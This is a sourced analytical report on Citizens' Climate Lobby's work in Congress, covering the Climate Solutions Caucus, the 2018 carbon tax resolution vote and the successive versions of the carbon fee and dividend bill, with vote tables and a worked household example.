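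She remembers being a little annoyed when her boss stopped in every corridor to talk to CCL volunteers while she was trying to keep him on schedule. Even volunteers who disagreed with him were polite. In a crowded House cafeteria, he remarked that the volunteers were everywhere.

Tyler told the story as a CCL employee, to encourage volunteers, so it is likely to be one of the better cases. Staffers who found the visits repetitive or soon forgot them have less reason to write about them. Her account is still useful because it shows that a warm reception is different from a commitment. The volunteers got a signature on their smaller request, but even this friendly office did not fully agree to the main one.

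### John Curtis of Utah

CCL's Utah volunteers developed an informal relationship with John Curtis, a Republican who entered the House in 2017 and the Senate in 2025. The relationship shows how close such contact can become and how hard it is to trace its effects. Tom Moyer served as a CCL liaison while Curtis was in the House. CCL published photographs of Curtis with Moyer and Lauren Barros, a local group leader, and at a ping-pong table with two state legislators playing behind him.

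In 2021 Curtis founded the Conservative Climate Caucus, a group of House Republicans who wanted their party to take part in the climate debate. Although he had a friendly relationship with CCL, he did not vote for the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022, and neither did any other House Republican. The act was the largest climate law of the period and greatly expanded subsidies for clean energy. Nothing establishes that Moyer's visits led to the caucus, and Curtis had reasons of his own, including young voters who worry about the climate.

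Tom Elder argued in the *Salt Lake Tribune* (*John Curtis' Conservative Climate Caucus is a fig leaf*, 2022) that Republicans had to address climate change to stay relevant to younger people but were offering nothing that would end the use of dirty fuels.

### The objection that courtesy costs legislators nothing

Elder's complaint points to a weakness in CCL's method. A legislator in a competitive district gains from looking concerned about climate change. Meeting friendly volunteers or joining a caucus helps the legislator look concerned without having to vote against the party. If the volunteers never criticise the legislator in public or work for an opponent, he or she can keep the benefit and vote as before.

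The most detailed version of this criticism comes from Climate Hawks Vote, a group that campaigns to elect strong supporters of climate policy. In December 2017 it called on the Climate Solutions Caucus, a bipartisan House group that CCL volunteers bring up with new members, to disband. Of the caucus's 31 Republicans, 25 had just voted for a tax bill that opened the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge to oil drilling. The vote table in *Climate Peacocks Must Disband* marks eight who had signed a letter about the refuge, five of whom voted for the bill. Climate Hawks Vote accused the Republicans of "posing and strutting with false concern" and said that Democrats who stayed would be giving them political cover.

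The charge against the caucus did not mention CCL, and a vote on an entire tax bill is an imprecise measure of anyone's views on climate. The letter strengthens the evidence because its signers had taken a position on the refuge itself. Curtis's caucus drew similar complaints. Craig Auster of the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that endorses candidates, said in E&E News' *Vulnerable House Republicans flock to climate caucus* that its members claim to care but do not vote for what would solve the crisis. Many members rejected this, and E&E News credited them with some legislative wins.

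Polling partly supports the critics. *The 21 Republicans Who Flouted Their Voters' Wishes on Clean Energy*, in The New Republic, cites figures for Jen Kiggans's Virginia district, where 60 per cent of people worry about global warming and 70 per cent support a full transition to clean energy by 2050. The magazine argues that such support has to become something people vote on. CCL's idea of salience requires only that members of Congress see that their constituents expect action.

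CCL answers these critics in its training materials, without naming them. It avoids tactics that shame or frighten legislators because it believes that members of Congress lack safety more than anything else and that these tactics make them feel less safe. It also says some strategies feel good to activists without persuading anyone in Congress. And its volunteers have to work with whoever wins an election, which would be difficult if they had campaigned against the winner. CCL stays out of campaigns by choice, since American tax law allows a 501(c)(4) group like it to endorse candidates as long as electoral politics is not its main activity.

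The answer accounts for why CCL makes no threats, but not for why a friendly legislator would defy party leaders. CCL relies on support from people the legislator already trusts. In one of its sample statements, a manufacturer thanks the legislator for a clean energy bill and says he and his colleagues will vote for them. So CCL does appeal to electoral interest, but only by offering votes as a reward. Legislators who expect to win those votes whatever their climate policy have little reason to change.

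Electoral punishment also has problems. Climate Hawks Vote endorsed Kara Eastman against Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican in the caucus, and Bacon beat her in 2018 and 2020. Carlos Curbelo, the Republican who founded the caucus, lost his seat in 2018, as did many other moderates. *Scott Peters named co-chair of bipartisan climate caucus*, from Peters' office, reports that the caucus languished afterwards. Defeating a moderate Republican may add a reliable Democratic vote for climate policy, but it also removes one of the few Republicans willing to work on a bipartisan bill.

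Some CCL volunteers see room for both approaches. *The Non-Partisan Environmental Group That Will Make You Feel Hopeful* (Gilchrist, 2019), a profile of the Boulder chapters, describes a student leader, Kelsey Grant, who planned to join a climate strike. Another member, Daniel Palken, said the movement needed more people both in the streets and in congressional offices, though he thought the offices were more effective. This division of labour could meet the objection if other groups supply the electoral pressure and legislators cannot use their good relations with CCL to deflect it.

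## The Climate Solutions Caucus, 2016 to 2026

Carlos Curbelo, a Republican, and Ted Deutch, a Democrat, founded the Climate Solutions Caucus in the House in February 2016. Both represented south Florida, where rising seas were already a concern. Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Climate Solutions Caucus*, a web page archived in February 2018, quotes the founding papers, which describe the caucus's purpose as educating members on "economically-viable options to reduce climate risk".

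Citizens' Climate Lobby (CCL) supported the caucus from the start. ThinkProgress, a left-leaning news site, credited CCL with a leading role in creating it, and CCL's *Bipartisan Climate Work Reignites In House Caucus* (2023) says the group helped it form and grow. The 2018 web page let supporters ask their representative to join and thank those who already had.

### The pairing rule

The co-chairs decided that the caucus would always have equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, according to a release that Broward News Beat (2017) reposted. FCNL (2019), a Quaker lobbying group, calls this the "Noah's Ark" rule, because members had to join in pairs, one from each party. Republicans were harder to find, so Democrats who wanted to join often needed a Republican to join with them.

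The rule balanced party totals more than it strictly paired individual members. In May 2018 three Republicans and two Democrats joined in the same week, according to Sunshine State News' *Climate Solutions Caucus Continues to Grow* (2018). Parity kept the caucus from becoming mostly Democratic, but it also gave the organisers a reason to accept any willing Republican, and the caucus did not require members to have a particular voting record.

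### Membership

The caucus grew fastest in 2017 and the first half of 2018, as Republicans headed into a difficult election. It peaked at 90 members, according to the earth science news magazine Eos. In November 2018 about a third of the Republican members seeking re-election lost, including Curbelo, and others had already chosen to retire.

When Deutch relaunched the caucus in June 2019, Francis Rooney, another Florida Republican, took Curbelo's place. The caucus had nearly twice as many Democrats as Republicans, and the co-chairs accepted the imbalance because strict parity would have meant dropping 19 Democrats. The caucus then did little until 2023, when E&E News reported another relaunch "after years of inaction". More than a dozen Republicans had joined, and the co-chairs announced equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans for the first time in over four years, according to the House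 Climate Solutions Caucus (2023).

Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, was a co-chair in 2023. In 2017 she campaigned for the seat held by Ryan Costello, one of the first Republicans to join the caucus. In July 2025 Scott Peters of California replaced her as Democratic co-chair, and she became a vice chair. Andrew Garbarino of New York has remained the Republican co-chair.

| Date | Republicans | Democrats | Total | Source |
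|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 10 | 10 | 20 | Broward News Beat |
| February 2018 | 35 | 35 | 70 | Citizens' Climate Lobby |
| End of 2018 | 45 | 45 | 90 | Eos |
| June 2019 | 22 | 41 | 63 | Eos |
| July 2023 | 28 | 29 | 57 | E&E News |
| 2025 | 28 | 28 | 56 | Climate Solutions Caucus |

The 2025 figure comes from the caucus's annual report and is the best available for the House. Some online listings give 64, which does not match their breakdown of 29 members from each party. No official register lists the members. The Committee on House Administration's *119th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2026) names only the officers of each caucus and leaves membership lists to the caucuses.

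Senators Mike Braun, an Indiana Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, started a Senate version in October 2019. *Bipartisan Senate Climate Solutions Caucus adds four new members*, from the Office of Senator Chris Coons, explains that it also aimed for equal numbers from each party. It acts as a group only when every member agrees. The usual count of 13 senators dates from the caucus's first Congress. Four of them (Braun, Marco Rubio, Mitt Romney and Debbie Stabenow) had left the Senate by the end of January 2025, so the count is out of date unless new members have replaced them one for one. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska has replaced Braun as the Republican co-chair.

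### The vote of July 2018

On 19 July 2018 the House voted on a resolution, written by third-ranking House Republican Steve Scalise, stating that a carbon tax "would be detrimental to American families and businesses". The resolution had no legal force, and the Senate took no action on it, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Anti-Climate Solutions Resolution* (2018). Twenty conservative groups had asked the Speaker of the House for the vote to get members on record before the November election, according to InsideClimate News' *House Votes to Denounce Carbon Taxes. Where Was the Climate Solutions Caucus?* (2018).

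CCL lobbied against the resolution. A briefing by the Republican Study Committee, a large group of conservative House members, listed CCL as an opponent and linked to a page where CCL asked supporters to request a no vote. The vote therefore tested CCL's influence as well as the caucus's.

The resolution passed 229 to 180. The caucus had 43 Republicans by then. CCL's February list and the announcements of new members in May and June identify 40 of them, and the roll call in the Congressional Record's *Expressing the Sense of Congress That a Carbon Tax Would Be Detrimental* (2018) gives their votes.

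| Republican caucus members | Number |
|---|---|
| Voted for the resolution | 32 |
| Voted against it | 4 |
| Voted "present", which counts for neither side | 1 |
| Absent | 2 |
| Delegate from American Samoa, who had no vote | 1 |
| Not identified | 3 |

Only six Republicans voted against the resolution, and InsideClimate News names them all, so none of the three unidentified members did. That leaves between 32 and 35 caucus Republicans in favour. At the time, Mother Jones (2018) implied 37 and ThinkProgress reported 39, but both figures are too high to account for the members who were absent or had no vote.

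The four who voted no were Curbelo, Ileana Ros-Lehtinen of Florida, Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania and Mia Love of Utah. The resolution would have failed if 25 of the 32 had joined them. Stephanie Murphy of Florida was the only Democrat in the caucus to vote for it.

All four who voted no had joined early. The first ten Republicans on CCL's list appear to be the ten who belonged in January 2017. Four of them voted against the resolution, four voted for it, Costello voted present, and Patrick Meehan of Pennsylvania had left Congress. The caucus had more than quadrupled its Republican membership in eighteen months, and every identifiable later recruit who voted supported the resolution.

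Even so, about one in ten caucus Republicans who voted yes or no opposed the resolution, compared with about one in a hundred other Republicans. Some of that gap must come from who chose to join, since a Republican from Miami had reasons to worry about sea level rise before the caucus existed.

Winchester, writing for CCL, compared the result with the June 2016 vote on the same resolution, when the caucus was four months old. The resolution passed that time by 237 to 163, and no Republican, not even Curbelo, voted against it. Winchester also noted that the number of cosponsors had fallen from 155 in 2013 to 82 in 2016 and 48 in 2018. The 2018 sponsors had less than three months to collect names, which may explain part of the drop.

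The vote was also an imperfect measure of support for CCL's own policy, because the resolution did not distinguish between a tax that the government keeps and a fee that it returns to households. Bob Inglis, the former Republican congressman on CCL's advisory board, wrote that he might have voted yes because the resolution was useless, and then presented a carbon tax that conservatives could support. Curbelo said the resolution offered "a false choice".

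### Whether membership was cover

When Matt Gaetz of Florida joined the caucus in November 2017, the Sierra Club, one of the largest American environmental groups, charged that the caucus gave its members political cover. Gaetz had introduced a bill that year to abolish the Environmental Protection Agency. Melinda Pierce, the club's legislative director, said that without votes for clean energy, membership would be "nothing more than a line on representatives' resumes". *Climate club* (Kurtz, 2017) reported that critics suspected Republicans of joining to help their re-election. The Democrats' campaign committee was targeting 30 of the 31 seats that Republican caucus members held. The committee's target list was long and included some safe seats, but an independent forecaster rated 19 of these members' races as competitive.

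Barbara Comstock of Virginia is one of the clearest examples. She joined in June 2017 while representing a Democratic-leaning district. ThinkProgress reported that, as a member, she voted for bills to stop the government from counting the social cost of carbon (an estimate of the damage each ton of emissions causes) and to block limits on methane leaks on public land. Mark Amodei of Nevada argued on his website, while a member, that the federal government should not favour one position over another on climate change. In 2016 he and Love each voted the way the League of Conservation Voters wanted only 3 per cent of the time.

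RL Miller, who leads Climate Hawks Vote, said after the July vote that the caucus had "no credibility" because most of its Republicans had not opposed the resolution. She would rather vote such Republicans out than reason with them. She also repeated her group's earlier complaint that Democrats who stayed in the caucus were giving the Republicans cover.

CCL's leaders replied to Pierce that they wanted as many members as possible, whatever their public position on warming. They hoped contact with colleagues who took climate change seriously would change minds, and at least one member said it had. Ros-Lehtinen told Matthews (2018), in *6 Republicans join Dems in opposing carbon tax resolution*, that her view of carbon taxes changed after she joined. She was not ready to support Curbelo's own carbon tax bill, but she did not want to "shut the door totally". She was also retiring, so she could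 not lose a primary over the vote.

Love's vote is harder for the critics to explain. After scoring 3 per cent, she voted against Scalise's resolution, which carried some risk in her conservative district. But she, Curbelo and Fitzpatrick were all in close races, and voting against party leaders may have helped them with moderate voters. Since each of the four was either retiring or fighting for a seat, the effect of the caucus on their votes cannot be separated from that of the election.

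Any Republicans who joined the caucus for electoral protection got little of it. A third of the Republican members who ran in 2018 lost, including Curbelo, who had one of the strongest climate records in his party. Nathan Gonzales, an election analyst, told Kurtz that breaking with the party on climate might lead some voters to reconsider a candidate. A spokesman for the Republican campaign committee expected taxes and health care to decide the election.

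Critics and defenders disagree most about what would have happened without the caucus. Miller assumed that Republicans without the political cover of membership would have lost to Democrats who supported climate laws. CCL assumed that most of those seats would stay Republican and that a Republican who had talked about climate change was better than one who had not. Both could be right about different districts, because the caucus had members in both swing and safe seats.

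### What the caucus did as a group

The caucus's best claim to a result came in July 2017. Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, proposed an amendment to remove the annual defence bill's requirement that the military study the effects of climate change. The Sierra Club's *A Bipartisan Caucus Aims to Propel Congress Forward on Climate Change* reports that the caucus rallied its members against the amendment and that the House rejected it. Nawaguna (2017), in *On Climate Issues, House GOP Warms Gradually*, called this a rare win. The vote preserved an existing provision and created no new policy.

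Beyond that, individual members mainly used the caucus to find partners. Some sought support for two members' bill to extend tax credits. Ten Republican members cosponsored a 2017 resolution calling it "a conservative principle" to be good stewards of the environment. In July 2018 Curbelo introduced a bill that would have ended the federal petrol tax, paused climate regulation and taxed carbon emissions, and that November a few members introduced a carbon dividend bill. Both were introduced by individual members, not on behalf of the caucus.

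The revived caucus has endorsed bills more often. In May 2024 the House Climate Solutions Caucus announced 29 bills that members wanted in the next farm bill. Congress extended the existing farm law that year instead of writing a new one. Members also questioned the Environmental Protection Agency about a delay over permits, and the co-chairs praised bipartisan work on permitting reform. In 2025 the caucus held nine discussions, on subjects including clean energy tax credits, power lines and mineral supplies. In ten years the caucus has not, as a group, carried a major climate bill through the House.

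In a caucus that needs both parties, members agree most easily to hear from experts and to support bills that already have sponsors from both parties. The caucus will struggle to do more, because any bill that divides the parties would also divide its members.

### Access and votes

CCL's volunteers often persuaded Republicans to join. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky mentioned his meetings with constituents when he joined in June 2018, and Citizens' Climate Lobby quoted him in its announcement, *Bipartisan Climate Solutions Caucus welcomes 6 new members, now at 84* (2018). Less than a month later, he voted for Scalise's resolution. Lee Zeldin of New York, who put photographs of his meeting with local CCL volunteers on his official website in November 2017, also voted for it. The caucus had not asked either man for a promise, so their votes did not break one.

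In 2019 CCL told volunteers that its first priority was still finding cosponsors for its carbon bill, and that joining the caucus was a useful second request for a member of Congress who was not ready to sign. The risk is that a legislator may treat this smaller step as enough.

Steve Valk, CCL's spokesman, said he had not expected most caucus Republicans to oppose Scalise. Party leaders assign committee seats and choose chairs, he explained, and they would hold a no vote against a member. He counted a handful of Republican no votes as a victory. His explanation is plausible, but it implies that friendly meetings and a bipartisan forum did little to offset the risk of punishment by party leaders. The caucus did better on Perry's amendment, where a Republican could defend military planning without appearing to support a tax.

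Three of the four members who had been willing to take the risk then left the House. Curbelo and Love lost in November 2018 and Ros-Lehtinen retired, so only Fitzpatrick remained when the caucus relaunched.

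## The carbon dividend bill, 2018 to 2024

For its first eleven years, Citizens' Climate Lobby (CCL) asked Congress for a policy that existed mostly as its own proposal. On 27 November 2018, three weeks after Carlos Curbelo lost his seat, Ted Deutch, who had founded the caucus with him, introduced the Energy Innovation and Carbon Dividend Act in the House. In *Introduction To The Energy Innovation Act*, CCL urged volunteers to give the bill their full support because it stayed close to the group's original plan and had a "real chance to pass through Congress". House members introduced the bill four times in five years, but no committee voted on it.

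### The fee, the dividend and the charge on imports

The 2023 version, U.S. Congress' *Energy Innovation and Carbon Dividend Act of 2023* (2023), starts the fee at $15 per metric ton of carbon dioxide, or the amount of another greenhouse gas that causes the same warming. The fee rises by $10 a year, or by $15 after a year in which the country misses the bill's emissions target, and both increases grow with inflation. The few companies that would pay it directly are coal mines, crude oil refineries, companies that feed natural gas into the transmission pipelines, and importers of these fuels. They would pass most of the cost on to their customers. Farmers and the armed forces would get the fee back on their fuel, as would plants that capture their carbon dioxide and store it permanently.

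The Treasury would put the revenue into a trust fund and pay it out every month, with one share for each adult and half a share for each child under 19. Recipients would have to be citizens or lawful residents. Running the dividend could cost up to 8 per cent of the revenue in each of the first five years and about 2 per cent after that, and the agencies that collect the fee could take a further 0.6 per cent. The dividend would be taxable but would not reduce anyone's eligibility for public benefits. The government would pay one month's dividend in advance, so households have some money before prices rise, and recover it over the following three years.

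The charge on imports is meant to stop manufacturers from escaping the fee by moving abroad. Importers of steel, aluminium, cement, glass, paper and chemicals would pay what a domestic producer would have paid on the same goods, and American exporters would get a refund. Households would not receive the revenue from this charge, which the bill allows the government to spend on running the charge and then on the Green Climate Fund, a United Nations fund for climate projects in poorer countries.

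### A household example

Take a family of two adults and two children whose purchases cause 40 tons of emissions a year, counting both the fuel they burn and the fuel others burn to make what they buy. Assume the fee covers 5 billion tons of emissions nationally, 260 million adults and 75 million children receive the dividend, companies pass on the whole fee, and administration costs as much as the bill allows. For the tenth year, assume the same population, no inflation, and a 30 per cent cut in emissions by both the family and the country.

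| | First year | Tenth year |
|---|---|---|
| Fee per ton | $15 | $105 |
| National revenue | $75bn | $368bn |
| Revenue left for dividends | $69bn | $358bn |
| Dividend per adult | $232 | $1,203 |
| Dividend for the family | $696 | $3,610 |
| Extra costs for the family | $600 | $2,940 |
| Gain before income tax | $96 | $670 |

If the family pays income tax at 12 per cent, its first-year gain shrinks to about $12, while a family that owes no income tax keeps the full $96. Such a family breaks even in the first year at about 46 tons. Four people emitting the national average of roughly 15 tons each would emit 60 tons and lose about $200, partly because each child gets only half a share. However, families with children usually emit less per head than adults who live alone.

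The gains are small compared with the price increases people would notice. Burning a gallon of petrol releases nearly 9 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so the fee would add about 13 cents to the price of a gallon in the first year and more than 90 cents in the tenth. Drivers would see the increase every time they filled up, but would have to compare a year of bills with a year of dividends to learn whether they had gained.

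### Four versions in the House

Deutch's bill began with two Republican and two Democratic cosponsors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress to Consider Carbon Fee Legislation* (2018), a law firm's notice to clients, names the Republicans as Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania and Francis Rooney of Florida. David Trott, a Michigan Republican, and four more Democrats joined later, according to LegiScan's *US HB7173* (2018). On 19 December, Chris Coons introduced a companion bill in the Senate with Jeff Flake, an Arizona Republican. The Carbon Pricing Leadership Coalition, in *Bipartisan carbon fee and dividend bill now before U.S. Congress*, called it the first bipartisan carbon tax bill active in both chambers. Flake had not sought re-election, and this was the last bill he sponsored in the Senate, according to LittleSis' *Sponsored by Supporters of 'Energy Innovation and Carbon Dividend Act' (HR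 2307)*, a page in a user-edited database. Both bills lapsed on 3 January 2019, less than six weeks after the House bill was introduced and about two weeks after the Senate bill.

Deutch and Rooney reintroduced the House bill on 24 January 2019, shortly after Democrats took control of the House. CCL's volunteers called their representatives and gave talks in their districts, as Winchester described in *State of the bill*. The bill had 32 cosponsors by the Easter recess, according to Citizens' Climate Lobby's *More Cosponsors For Energy Innovation Act*, and eleven more signed in June. ProPublica's *H.R.763* (2019) lists a final total of 86 cosponsors, with Rooney the only Republican, while CCL's own posts give 85.

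In a post on ten of the June cosponsors, Citizens' Climate Lobby (CCL) credited volunteers in their districts. Some of this credit is probably fair, because cosponsors signed on steadily over many months instead of all at once. But volunteers were often lobbying members who already agreed with them. CCL's liaison to Denny Heck, a Washington State Democrat who signed on in the spring, said the volunteers had known "from the outset" that he was receptive to carbon pricing.

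Volunteers also sought support from local governments. Emanuel Cleaver, a Missouri Democrat, became the 60th cosponsor months after Kansas City passed a resolution in favour of a carbon fee and dividend, according to Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Energy Innovation Act Reaches 60 Cosponsors!*. The Congressional Record (2019) lists a petition for the bill from the city council of Portsmouth, New Hampshire, among those referred to committees. A resolution helps most when the local representative is undecided, but the City of Los Altos, California, prepared one with copies for its two senators and for Anna Eshoo, who had cosponsored the bill since 2018.

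Deutch introduced the third version of his bill on 1 April 2021 with 28 original cosponsors (U.S. Congress, *Energy Innovation and Carbon Dividend Act of 2021*, 2021), all of whom had cosponsored the previous version. It had 40 cosponsors by the end of the month, and ProPublica's *H.R.2307* (2021) gives a final total of 95, all Democrats. Plural's *Energy Innovation and Carbon Dividend Act of 2021* (2021) lists 96 names because it includes Deutch. Citizens' Climate Lobby, in *Carbon pricing bill would supercharge effect of IRA subsidies, cut carbon pollution*, claimed that no other carbon pricing bill had attracted as many cosponsors. Deutch and his 95 cosponsors were still fewer than half of the 218 votes needed to pass a bill in a full House.

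Deutch left Congress in 2022. Salud Carbajal introduced the fourth version with Scott Peters, a fellow California Democrat, on 27 September 2023. Republicans controlled the House again, and only 32 Democrats cosponsored the bill, according to the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *Energy Innovation and Carbon Dividend Act* (2023). Congress Docket's *Energy Innovation and Carbon Dividend Act of 2023* (2023) lists the last action as a referral to two subcommittees on 17 December 2024, less than three weeks before that Congress ended.

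| Bill | Introduced | Democratic cosponsors | Republican cosponsors | Furthest stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 7173 | November 2018 | 6 | 3 | Three committees | LegiScan |
| S. 3791 (Senate) | December 2018 | 0 | 1 | Introduced | U.S. Congress |
| H.R. 763 | January 2019 | 85 | 1 | Subcommittee on Energy | ProPublica, LegiScan |
| H.R. 2307 | April 2021 | 95 | 0 | Subcommittee on Energy | ProPublica, Plural |
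| H.R. 5744 | September 2023 | 32 | 0 | Subcommittees on energy, trade and Social Security | AIP, Congress Docket |

Referral to a subcommittee is routine and does not mean anyone intends to act. From 2019 to 2022, the chairs who could have moved the bill were Democrats, and they did not bring it to a vote either.

The bill changed as it lost its Republican cosponsors. The early versions would have suspended some of the Environmental Protection Agency's powers to regulate greenhouse gases, a concession to businesses and to Republicans who preferred a price to regulation. By 2023 the suspension was gone. The targets also became stricter. Fairfax County's *Overview of the U.S. Energy Innovation and Carbon Dividend Act of 2019* (2019), a briefing for the county board, gives annual cuts for the 2019 bill that add up to 90 per cent of 2016 emissions by 2050. The cuts in the 2021 bill add up to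 100 per cent of 2010 emissions.

### The attempt to pass a carbon price in 2021

Democrats won the presidency and both chambers of Congress in the 2020 elections and could now use budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass tax and spending laws by simple majority. A carbon fee and dividend suited this procedure better than regulation did, because the fee raises money and the dividend spends it. The Senate was split 50–50, with Vice President Kamala Harris breaking ties, so Democrats could pass a law without Republican votes if all their own senators supported it.

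CCL timed its campaign to influence the climate package Congress was preparing in 2021. In *The Energy Innovation and Carbon Dividend Act of 2021 hits the House*, Valk (2021) told volunteers that the package was planned for the summer and that support for Deutch's bill would matter to it. Volunteers collected cosponsors, and CCL asked its supporters to call and write to their senators and the White House in favour of a carbon price. The cosponsors were of limited use at this point because they were in the House, and the decision lay with the Senate, where Deutch's 2021 bill had no companion.

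The Democrats' main climate measure that summer was a programme to pay electricity companies that added clean power quickly and charge those that did not. Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator from the coal state of West Virginia, opposed it, and by mid-October it was clear the programme would not survive. Ron Wyden, who chaired the Senate's tax committee, had been working on a carbon price, and he and other senators offered it as a replacement. Manchin ruled it out within days. The White House also had reason to be cautious, because President Biden had promised not to raise taxes on anyone earning less than $400,000 a year, and a fee that raised the price of petrol would look like breaking that promise even if a rebate covered the cost. The outline Biden published on 28 October included about $555 billion for clean energy and climate but no general carbon price. The Inflation Reduction Act,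 which Democrats finally passed in August 2022, did not include one either.

### Why the bill failed

Only four Republicans ever cosponsored any version of the bill, including Flake in the Senate, and no new House Republican signed after 2018. Flake and Trott were about to leave Congress, and Rooney did not run again in 2020. Fitzpatrick stayed but put his name to a new version of Curbelo's carbon tax bill instead. CCL's courteous visits to Republican offices continued throughout but won no new signatures, as one would expect after the 2018 vote on Scalise's resolution. The lack of Republican support explains why the bill could not pass as an ordinary law, which needs 60 votes in the Senate, but does not by itself explain why it did not pass in 2021, when Republican votes were unnecessary.

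Fear of higher energy prices explains 2021 better. Manchin and Biden had different reasons, but both wanted to avoid blame for charging voters more. Opponents had argued from the start that the bill would harm the economy. In *Latest Bipartisan Carbon Tax Folly*, an attack on the 2018 version, the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute predicted sizable harm, though it admitted that it knew of no technical study of the bill's effects. Carbon pricing had also struggled in states where Democrats are strong. In *Beyond Carbon Pricing*, the Center for Progressive Reform notes that Washington State's voters twice rejected a carbon tax, and that Republican senators in Oregon left the state to block a cap-and-trade programme, under which companies trade a limited number of permits to pollute.

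One objection from the left was that the bill would suspend the Environmental Protection Agency's powers. Some environmentalists withheld their support for this reason, and the Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group, opposed the 2019 version because of it. CCL replied on its page *Carbon Pricing and The Clean Air Act* that the suspension would last only ten years, and that the bill would cut emissions by over a billion tons more than the 2030 goal of the Clean Power Plan, Barack Obama's rule for power plants, which was not in force. If the country missed its targets after ten years, the agency would have to regulate.

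A deeper objection was that a carbon price is the wrong tool for getting emissions to zero. The Niskanen Center's *The role of carbon pricing in deep decarbonization* reports an argument by Anthony Patt and Johan Lilliestam that a price makes companies look for the cheapest reductions first, which stops being useful once every reduction is necessary. The objection is less persuasive against a fee that rises every year without a fixed limit, because the expensive reductions eventually become worth making too. Left-wing critics do not seem to have kept many Democrats from supporting the bill. Barbara Lee, Jamie Raskin and Jan Schakowsky, all prominent progressives, were among the original cosponsors in 2021.

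The bill also competed with other carbon pricing bills and with subsidies. *Carbon Pricing Proposals in the 115th Congress*, a fact sheet by the Washington climate policy group C2ES, counts nine carbon pricing bills in 2017 and 2018, and C2ES counted nine again in 2021 and 2022. Coons himself introduced a different one in July 2019. These bills probably took few cosponsors from Deutch, since a House member could cosponsor several at once, but they show that supporters had not settled on one plan. Subsidies were more serious competition because they let Democrats act on climate while lowering some prices. Once the Inflation Reduction Act had passed, the remaining case for a carbon fee was harder to make. CCL argued that a fee would make the subsidies work better, but the number of cosponsors fell by about two thirds. Some of that fall must come from the Republican takeover of the House and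 the bill's later introduction date.

The hardest explanation to test is that CCL applied too little pressure. *The Green New Deal and the Future of Carbon Pricing* cites a 2020 survey in which 60 per cent of Americans called climate change a major threat, but the bill lacked supporters who would risk something for it. Every House Democrat voted for the Inflation Reduction Act, including those who had cosponsored a carbon fee, which the act left out. That was reasonable, since the alternative was probably no climate law, but it meant that party leaders could leave out the fee without losing their votes. Cosponsoring had required even less of members. The cap-and-trade bill of Henry Waxman and Edward Markey had hardly any cosponsors, but it passed the House in 2009 by 219 votes to 212 because party leaders wanted it. The Senate never voted on it.

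Republican refusal and fear of higher energy prices explain most of the bill's failure. Without Republican support, the bill depended on Democrats, and the fear of higher prices gave a cautious White House and Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator from coal-producing West Virginia, reason to reject it. Subsidies account for much of the bill's decline after 2022. More pressure from CCL probably would not have changed the result in 2021, because Donald Trump had won West Virginia by nearly 40 points. More pressure might have got the bill a committee vote while Democrats controlled the House, which it never received.

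### Danny Richter's view in 2025

Danny Richter, an oceanographer who became a CCL volunteer and then its vice president of government affairs, worked on the bill during his nine years on its staff. He left in 2022 and now directs the Pricing Carbon Initiative, a network of people interested in carbon pricing. CCL still calls him its policy fellow, and in July 2025 it recommended his interview in Resources' *Carbon Pricing Is Dead. Long Live Carbon Pricing!* to its volunteers. The title comes from the host, Kristin Hayes of the research institute Resources for the Future, and Richter does not think carbon pricing is dead.

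His main argument was that Americans generalise from their own country. He said that every other developed economy has a carbon price, as do fourteen American states, and that carbon prices cover 24 per cent of the world's emissions. He also argued that governments tend to keep a carbon price once they have it, and predicted that Canada would scale its price back but keep it. Canada cancelled the consumer part of its carbon price from April 2025, before the interview came out, and kept the part that applies to large industrial companies. His prediction was therefore partly right, but the cancelled part was the closest large-scale equivalent of CCL's plan, since it charged for fuel and returned most of the money to households.

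Richter's best American example also gives little support to the dividend. After the two ballot defeats, Washington State's legislature passed a cap-and-invest law, which sells pollution permits and spends the revenue on public projects. Opponents tried to repeal it by ballot in 2024 and lost. Campaigners told Richter that they had said nothing about climate and talked about what the money was paying for, and that some conservative counties had swung by 40 points or more. One campaign cannot settle the question, but voters there chose to keep spending on visible projects after rejecting a tax that would have returned most of its revenue to them through tax cuts.

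Richter divides federal proposals into four generations. The first was Bill Clinton's proposed energy tax, and the second was the Waxman–Markey bill. CCL's bill belongs to the third, which charged for carbon across the whole economy. The fourth, he said, starts with a border charge. Its proposals cover only certain industries, charge only for emissions above a set level per unit of output, and leave open how to spend the revenue. The border charge could have been removed from CCL's bill without much harm, but it is essential to the newer bills.

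Richter thought the most important example was the Foreign Pollution Fee Act, a Republican proposal to charge importers according to the carbon emitted in making their goods. According to its text, the fee is not a carbon price, and Richter agreed that without a domestic price it is only a tariff. He was encouraged that President Trump had complained about other countries exporting their pollution, which he took as a sign that the idea of making polluters pay was gaining ground. Such a tariff would keep one of the smaller parts of CCL's bill, the charge on imports, but drop the two that gave the policy its name, the fee on American emissions and the guaranteed payments to households.

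By then, CCL itself had stopped leading with a carbon price. In a 2023 announcement, the group still called the bill "pretty much our favorite climate policy ever", but the requests it listed for the July 2025 lobby day, a week after the interview, did not include a carbon price.

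## Laws on clean energy, forests and permitting

Citizens' Climate Lobby (CCL) began adding other requests while it was still campaigning for the carbon dividend bill. Some of the smaller bills it supported had sponsors in both parties and a real chance of passing. By 2026 CCL was putting permitting reform and forests ahead of carbon pricing. It had also taken on work outside Congress. *CCL News* describes a campaign with Rewiring America, a group that promotes electric appliances, in which volunteers share the group's material in their communities. Several of the bills CCL supported have become law, but it is hard to establish how much CCL contributed.

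### Help for farmers and a study of imports

Farmers can earn carbon credits by storing carbon in soil or cutting emissions, then sell the credits to companies. They often don't know whom to trust in this market, so the Growing Climate Solutions Act set up a Department of Agriculture programme to certify advisers and inspectors. Senators Mike Braun and Debbie Stabenow introduced the bill in 2020, and CCL's volunteers raised it as a second request alongside the carbon bill. The Senate passed it 92 to 8 in June 2021, and Congress enacted it in December 2022 as part of a large spending law.

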